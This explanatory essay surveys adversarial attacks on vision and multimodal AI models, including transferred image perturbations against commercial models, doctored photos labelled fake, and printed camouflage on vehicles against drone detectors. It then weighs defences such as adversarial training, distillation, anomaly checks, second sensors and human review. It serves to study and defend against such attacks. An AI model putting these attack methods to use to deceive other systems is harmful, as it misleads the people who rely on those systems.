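The gap probably overstates how robust Phi-4 is. The attack used no information about Phi-4, and a search aimed at it would probably find smaller changes that work. However, some of the larger alterations changed what the picture showed, so Phi-4's answer was not always a mistake. The evidence comes from one pair of models tested on very small pictures. It supports the modest claim that the large model shares some of the small one's weakness, but a pattern generally has to be stronger to exploit it.

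### Attacks on commercial models

Companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, so an outsider has to compute an attack on openly available models and hope that it transfers. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that an early attack on Google's Bard succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, while its own attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) reports an average success rate of 81.4 per cent against leading multimodal models when the attack is computed on three open models, and 60.0 per cent when it is computed on one. These papers do not all measure success in the same way, so the figures do not establish a trend. They do show that neither large size nor secret parameters are enough to protect commercial models.

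In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only techniques known for years. They altered photographs so that a model would respond to something other than what a person sees. In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, so that a model would associate them with the phrase "fake news", then asked models whether the photographs were authentic. In another, they altered portraits of ten celebrities so that each celebrity would look to the model like one of the other nine.

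| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the person shown | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
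| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |

Making a model give a wrong answer was much easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. The easier attack is enough to hide a truck, because any label other than "truck" will do.

The alterations were small, usually at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, but Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note that they leave faint visible traces. A model may therefore have called some photographs fake simply because they looked tampered with. This explanation does not apply to the celebrity test when a model names the intended person.

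Prominent text made the attacks harder, probably because the models read text well. An attack on a picture of a medicine box took up to 32 steps, and altering only the photograph in a news article failed as long as the surrounding text was intact. When a picture contains several sources of information, a model can recover from damage to one of them if the attacker doesn't alter the others.

The percentages make these results look like stronger evidence for the argument about larger models than they are. The attackers worked from open models such as CLIP, not from phone classifiers trained on a narrow library. Even the smaller CLIP versions have vision encoders with over 80 million parameters. Commercial models may well contain encoders trained in a similar way. If the attacks transfer because of that similarity, they show little about what a phone classifier and a commercial model have in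 common.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on shopping agents, has figures that point in this direction. Its attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time against a standard CLIP encoder. Against other encoders the rate was much lower:

| Target encoder | Parameters, roughly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 300 million | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 8 billion | 52% |
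| SigLIP-SO400M | 400 million | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 6 billion | 39% |

The attack fooled an 8-billion-parameter model in the CLIP family more often than it fooled SigLIP, which is about twenty times smaller and was trained differently. The paper describes the test as preliminary and reports rounded figures. If the pattern holds, training method is a better predictor than size of which weaknesses models share.

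In the same paper, an attack computed on a single open model fooled GPT-4o only 13 to 16 per cent of the time, while one computed on two models together succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Adding two more models raised this only to 45 per cent. An attack that has to work on two models at once can't depend on features peculiar to either, so it is more likely to use something a third model has also learned.

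### Whether more reasoning time helps

Longer reasoning might help a large model detect deceptive inputs. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* with OpenAI's o1 family, whose models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. The success rate of many text attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

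The image tests used a version called o1-v and Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Bard. More reasoning improved o1-v's accuracy on the altered pictures, but also on the unaltered versions and on the natural photographs of ImageNet-Adversarial. So part of the gain probably came from better classification in general rather than resistance to attack.

The gain was also small. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate against o1-v fell from 46 to 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning shown. The pictures were not designed for o1-v, so an attack aimed at it would presumably succeed more often.

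McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning can help only if the encoder passes on a usable description of the attacked image. They tested this on Attack-Bard by asking models either to answer at once or to write out reasoning steps first. One of the models, Delta2-LLaVA, had been trained on attacked images.

| Model | Unaltered pictures: at once | Unaltered pictures: with steps | Attacked pictures: at once | Attacked pictures: with steps |
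|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two larger models chose from 1,000 labels and the two LLaVA models from 30, so their scores are not comparable with each other, but comparisons within each row still hold. Written steps helped the prepared model as much on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones. They helped the others less on attacked pictures, and Llama hardly at all, despite its 90 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen still gained 5 to 6.5 points on attacked pictures. The researchers do not count these gains as significant under their strict threshold, but it is safer to conclude that the steps helped less than that they did not help at all.

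In one example, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the wrong answer for an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. It mentioned the snout four times but wrote that the snout was absent. After the researchers made its vision encoder more robust, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The language model identified the snout as relevant in both cases, but the information it received from the encoder changed. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning cannot restore what the encoder has lost.

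This evidence doesn't establish how well reasoning helps a model recognize a painted object. An attacker computes a faint overlay to corrupt the encoder's output, and the corruption can affect every cue at once, whereas stripes painted on a truck leave other cues, such as the wheels, visible.

### Patterns on real objects

An attacker who alters an image file can set every pixel exactly. A pattern on a real object has to survive printing and changes in light, distance and camera angle, and the attacker cannot alter the background. Researchers have still made such attacks work in some cases. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes a stop sign that a model no longer recognised after someone put black and white stickers on it. Another team 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a vision program classify it as a rifle.

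These cases prove that such deception is possible, but not that it would be practical in a war. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined its practicality for RAND, an American research institute, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They considered an army that wants to hide a valuable vehicle from an opponent's automated surveillance.

To test how much an attacker needs to know, researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 pictures to 73 per cent accuracy, then attacked it with different amounts of information. An attacker who knew every parameter reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent. One who knew neither the design nor the training pictures, and had to build a substitute from separate data, still reduced it to 18 per cent. Keeping a network's details secret therefore gives limited protection against attacks on picture files, at least when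 the attacker can train a similar network.

In an outdoor test, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors. Adding the patterns to the images by computer cut detection rates to nearly zero, but the printed versions worked much less well. At low heights, the printed patterns could make a detector mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

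If each pixel covers 20 centimetres of the vehicle, a pattern with details 5 centimetres across blurs into an average colour. Stripes half a metre wide would still be visible at the same distance. Broad stripes are therefore easier for a camera to pick up than a computed pattern, but nobody has tuned them to fool the detector. The overlay that van Lier and colleagues computed worked at several distances, but they added it to the video frames, which avoids the blurring.

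The RAND researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the much greater distances from which military surveillance aircraft operate, which rules out putting one on a moving vehicle. That estimate does not apply to small attack drones, which come far closer to their targets, but even they would usually have to flag a truck from more than 30 metres away.

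They also calculate that even if a pattern worked 99 per cent of the time, the detector would identify the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred, or once every 3.3 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. This treats each frame as an independent chance of detection. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the detector may miss the vehicle in many frames in a row, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than the average suggests. However, a moving drone keeps changing its distance and angle, and the pattern has to work at each new position.

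RAND judges that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. The outdoor test covered one vehicle and a few patterns, and the researchers did not study decoys, which are meant to cause false alarms.

### Patterns that give themselves away

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector can make it easier for another to find. Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* describes pasting ten published patterns onto satellite pictures and training a detector to look for the patterns. The detector scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. An army could run such a detector alongside the normal one.

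In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) then tried to design patterns that would be harder to notice. He computed 24 patterns, many partly transparent, and pasted them onto buses, cars, trucks and vans in pictures taken by drones. On the same scale, the vehicle detector averaged 0.55 without the patterns and 0.38 with them, while the detector trained to find patterns averaged 0.68. Of the 24 patterns, 19 were easier to detect than the plain vehicles. Larger and more opaque patterns hid the vehicles better but were also easier to find.

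Two black-and-white patterns were exceptions. They reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38, and the pattern detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the ten patterns he used to train the pattern detector. If so, the pattern detector shares the vehicle detector's weakness and depends on what its own training library contains. He tested the patterns only in edited pictures, so it is unknown whether these two would work when painted on a real truck.

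## What reduces the failures and what each remedy costs

Van Etten's pattern detector did worst on patterns that looked unlike its training examples, and the obvious remedy is to add such patterns to the training set. Developers can likewise add images of repainted objects to the training set of an ordinary classifier that fails on them.

### Retraining on the new appearance

To retrain a classifier, developers photograph the altered object, label the pictures and continue training. The number of pictures they need depends on how strongly the old ones point the other way. In the two-cue library of 10,000 pictures, 580 combine a truck-like outline with paint that points to "not truck", and only 90 of those show trucks. A model fitted to the library therefore answers "not truck". Suppose developers add n pictures of repainted trucks, nine in ten of them with a clear outline. The answer changes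 once

90 + 0.9n > 490

which takes 445 new pictures. The model then recognises nine in ten repainted trucks, but it also calls the 490 other objects trucks. Its accuracy on the original library falls from 98 to 94 per cent.

A real network may need far fewer pictures, because it can learn stripes as a separate cue. Hardly anything else in the library is both striped and truck-shaped, so a network could learn to label that combination a truck and keep using green to recognize the other trucks. But this rule would not cover the next paint pattern, which fits the experts' expectation that any one paint scheme would work only briefly.

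Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, took a detector trained on one collection of pills, kept its feature layers fixed and retrained the rest on five new types of pill. With one labelled example of each type, the detector named the new pills in cluttered pictures about as well as it did with ten. However, this measure counts only the pills the detector located, and the detector missed many more when pills overlapped heavily. Detectors first trained on realistic pictures of several pills coped better than those trained on single pills against plain backgrounds, even though the realistic collection covered 32 types of pill and the plain one covered 196.

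A repainted truck may be harder to learn than a new pill, because the network must first unlearn an association between green and "truck".

Retraining can also erase useful knowledge, especially if developers change many parameters using few pictures. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining only some layers matched or beat the usual methods on seven tasks. For corrupted images, retraining only the first few layers worked best. Averaging the old and new parameters also limits how much the model forgets. Retraining depends mainly on data, since someone has to notice and photograph the new appearance before a model of any size can learn it.

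### Varying colour and texture in advance

Developers can also vary the appearance of the training images in advance. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet images repainted in random styles made it rely much more on shape, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 16 percentage points.

Training a network on one distortion may not protect it against a similar one. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted pictures in 16 categories. The networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people.

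*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to repainting. ResNet-50 was retrained on ImageNet with semi-transparent coloured shapes laid over half of the pictures. After three passes through the dataset, the network came close to human accuracy on masked pictures. The protection extended to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours, which suggests that this training may not prepare a classifier for unknown paint. However, the training masks used at most two colour schemes, and a much wider range might work better.

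Image generators could supply that range cheaply, but generated pictures are poor substitutes for photographs. *Fast and Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 classifiers trained on 100 ImageNet categories:

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 500 per category | 77.1% | 30.8% | 21.1% |
| Generated by FLUX.2-klein | 17.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Generated with an adapted method ("base-first") | 39.9% | 22.6% | 16.3% |

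The classifier in the last row lost a smaller share of its accuracy on renditions and sketches than the one trained on real pictures, but it still scored lower on both. These rows do not include a classifier trained on real photographs with generated pictures of repainted vehicles added.

Model size may help as well. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing models on changes such as shifted hues, coloured masks, pasted objects and artistic styles. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had previously classified correctly. When they separated the effects of size and data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a failure rate about 12.5 percentage points lower, compared with only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in training pictures. The models also differed in design and in the quality of their training data, so these figures may not measure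 the effect of size alone. Better evidence comes from the four DINOv2 encoders, which share a training collection of 142 million pictures. The larger ones failed less often, and the largest had the lowest failure rate of all 36 models, at 10.3 per cent. Varied training still depends mainly on data, because it works best when the variations include the kind of change that appears later.

### Training against the worst case

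Adversarial training replaces each training picture with the most damaging version that a program can find. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the picture and L for the loss. The limit ε is usually 8 brightness steps out of 255 for small pictures and 4 for ImageNet.

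Training alternates between altering a picture and adjusting the network. The program starts with a small random change to the picture. In each of ten rounds, it calculates which way to shift each pixel value to raise the loss, shifts every value by 2 steps, and moves any value more than 8 steps from the original back to that limit. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. Each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

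The method works far better than random noise. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.8 per cent on unaltered pictures and zero under attack, according to RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant networks. In April 2026 the top network was still Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024, which scored 93.7 per cent on unaltered pictures and 73.7 per cent under attack. The second-place network initially scored 75.3 per cent under attack, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.1. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best score under attack is only 42.7 per cent.

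#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

An adversarially trained network usually loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures, because it has to stop relying on faint patterns that predict labels but that an attacker can easily change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench. The 30 ImageNet networks scored on average 8.5 points lower than ordinary networks of the same design. Bunzel took some of the ordinary scores from older training recipes, so the full loss may be larger. The most robust ImageNet network scored 78.8 per cent on unaltered pictures and 62.1 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 91.0 per cent on unaltered pictures.

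Losing 8 points of accuracy to resist computed patterns might be worthwhile for a content filter that people try to evade every day, but it would not be for a medical scanner that no attacker can reach.

#### What size and data add

Larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. With one 2021 method, a network of about 11 million parameters reached 58.5 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and one of 267 million reached 66.1 per cent. Better training data also helps. In 2023 another team reached 70.7 per cent with the same larger design, using half as many generated training pictures but a better generator.

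Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted formulas to the results. If the generated pictures were as good as real ones, one of the formulas reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing N shrinks only the first term and increasing D only the second, so the two should grow together. E remains however large both become.

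The formula also helps people who need small models. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more pictures scored about one point higher than an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters, using the same amount of training compute. Halving a network from its most efficient size raises the training compute by only about 10 per cent. But the 79-million-parameter network is still about twenty times the size of the smallest MobileNetV4.

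The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent. The 2024 methods would need about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 data-centre processors to match people. Part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test, because some attacks change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of their best network's 2,629 errors to be of this kind. Excluding those pictures raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

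#### Adversarial training on web pictures

Adversarial training can also damage what a model learned from the web. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared two existing ways of fine-tuning CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures, called TeCoA and FARE, with their own model, ΔCLIP. They trained ΔCLIP's image encoder on attacked web pictures from the start. Only the second column of the table shows accuracy under attack:

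| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ObjectNet | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 89.1% | 61.0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 74.4% | 54.2% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 56.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 68.3% |

TeCoA barely lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but it scored 32 points below OpenAI's CLIP on ObjectNet, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss most of the damage. ΔCLIP, which was trained on adversarially altered web pictures, avoided much of that damage, but adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation to training that already requires a lot. ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models and learned from different pictures, so its lead does not come from the method alone.

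A language model that uses a robust encoder faces the same trade-off. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested different encoders in a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. One robust encoder raised the average captioning score on attacked pictures from 9.6 to 55.0 but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 100.3 to 87.6. (These scores are not percentages.)

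#### Why it does little for repainted objects

Adversarial training protects only against the changes the inner maximum covers. Green paint stays green under small pixel shifts, so a network can complete this training and still rely on the color. In principle, the maximum could cover paint schemes instead, but developers would then need a program that repaints objects realistically.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks classify objects as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks labelled differently, for example as "garbage truck" and "lion", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's answers about half the time on the pictures made to divide it from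 another network. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two networks matches each answer. A better test used 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These matched people's answers 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on model size, data and computing power together, and a small classifier gains less from it than a large one. For repainted objects, the choice of changes to train against matters more than any of these.

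### Teaching a small model from a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the softmax values of a large one, the teacher. Values of 87 per cent for truck, 12 for bus and 2 for tent give the student more information than the single label "truck".

A student model can learn to match its teacher's labels without using the same features. Suppose the teacher recognises trucks by their outline, but every truck it labels for the student is green. The student can then match those labels perfectly by using colour. If the pictures include trucks in many colours, the student has to use another feature. Developers need to collect varied pictures but don't need to label them, because the teacher does that.

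The DINOv2 encoders suggest that distillation can pass some robustness from a large model to a smaller one. Meta distilled the smaller versions from the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with people on masked pictures, the 87-million-parameter version was one of the two models closest to human accuracy. They did not test the same model trained without a teacher, so the result may be due to the varied training pictures rather than distillation.

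Pruning, another kind of compression, can preserve most of a network's resistance to attack. RobustBench lists a pruned network that scores 57.1 per cent under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best unpruned network of the same design from 2019. *AdaGAT* (2025) instead trains a guide network and a target network together, so that the guide can adapt as the target learns.

A student model's size still limits how smoothly it can fit noisy data, as Bubeck and Sellke proved. Within that limit, its robustness depends on the quality of the teacher and on the images the teacher labels. A larger model can therefore help train a classifier for a device that is too small to run the larger model.

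### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Developers can add a check that withholds a classifier's answer when a picture looks unfamiliar. The simplest check requires the highest softmax value to reach a set minimum. Another compares the encoder's embedding of the picture with those of the training pictures and flags the picture if none is close.

Softmax values are a weak basis for such a check. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned more than 90 per cent confidence to a category. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting pictures varied in more than 130,000 independent directions out of a possible 150,528, whereas real photographs of one category vary in about 20. A network can therefore assign high confidence to a vast range of pictures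 that look nothing like the object. Networks trained to resist attacks did better, but even the best remained far from human perception.

Disagreement between two networks can also be used to flag possible errors. With two of the ResNet-50 copies from D'Amour and colleagues, this would flag about half of the ObjectNet pictures and a sixth of the ordinary ones, and it would double the computation. Some of the flags on ordinary pictures would be useful, because when the two copies disagree, at least one must be wrong.

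Other methods look for signs of an attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that attacked images are "falsely stable" inside CLIP, and uses this to push them away from the attacker's result without retraining the model. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) uses differences in distribution between attacked and ordinary images. An ordinary surface change, such as a new coat of paint, may show neither sign because it wasn't designed to fool the model.

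Even a good alarm for unfamiliar pictures produces mostly false alarms when such pictures are rare. Suppose a hospital's software reads 1,000 scans, 10 of them from a new type of scanner. An alarm that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest sends about 58 scans to a doctor, 50 of them needlessly. The hospital might accept that, but a car camera that takes 20 pictures a second would produce one false alarm every second at the same rate. Reducing this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 72,000, and an alarm that strict would miss many more unfamiliar pictures.

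A classifier that declines to answer needs a fallback, such as a car slowing down or a doctor reading the scan. A larger encoder may separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones better, but whether declining is useful depends mostly on how the whole system is designed.

### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor helps most when it measures something the surface change doesn't affect. Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, so a car's paint makes little difference to it. A pharmacy machine could weigh a pill as well as photograph it. Analysts of the striped trucks had a similar reason to doubt that the paint would work, because of thermal cameras.

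Suppose a camera system misses 40 of 100 repainted trucks and a thermal system misses 20. If their errors are unrelated, only about 8 trucks will get past both. Combining the systems would help less if they tend to miss the same trucks, as is also true of two image models.

The rule for combining the sensors also matters. Suppose the camera wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects and the thermal system 3 per cent, again with unrelated errors:

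| Rule | Trucks missed, out of 100 | Other objects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 40 | 2% |
| Flag if either sensor reports a truck | 8 | 4.9% |
| Flag only if both report a truck | 52 | 0.06% |

An automatic brake that must avoid false stops might require both sensors to detect an obstacle, and it would then miss more of the repainted trucks than the camera alone would.

Errors from different real sensors are usually related. Fog, for example, weakens both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The second sensor's software also needs its own training images and can learn its own shortcuts. If every truck in the thermal training images has a warm engine, the system may miss a parked truck whose engine is cold. The extra sensor adds cost, weight and power use, which matter more on a drone than in a car. Adding a sensor is a change to the system's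 design that works with small models, but it still needs suitable data.

### Human review

People are good at recognising objects with altered surfaces. In Zimmerli and colleagues' test, six people identified more than 93 per cent of the pictures even under the most opaque masks. The best models misidentified about 13 per cent of the pictures that people got right.

People also make mistakes when an attack changes what a picture seems to show. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was about 64 per cent, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 scored 44 per cent on the attacked pictures. The pictures were tiny and there were only three reviewers, but the result suggests that human answers should not be treated as always correct.

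The larger problem is workload. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each picture can check 720 an hour, so the car camera with one false alarm a second would need five reviewers. A driver who takes two seconds to check a warning at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in that time, so the car has to slow down before the driver answers. When most alarms are false, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking closely.

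Reviewers who check only what the software flags never find the objects it misses. Checking a random sample of the unflagged pictures would show how common misses are and supply new training examples, but usually too late to prevent a particular miss. How well human review works therefore depends on system design, especially which pictures reach a person and how much time that person has. A better model can reduce the number of pictures that need checking.
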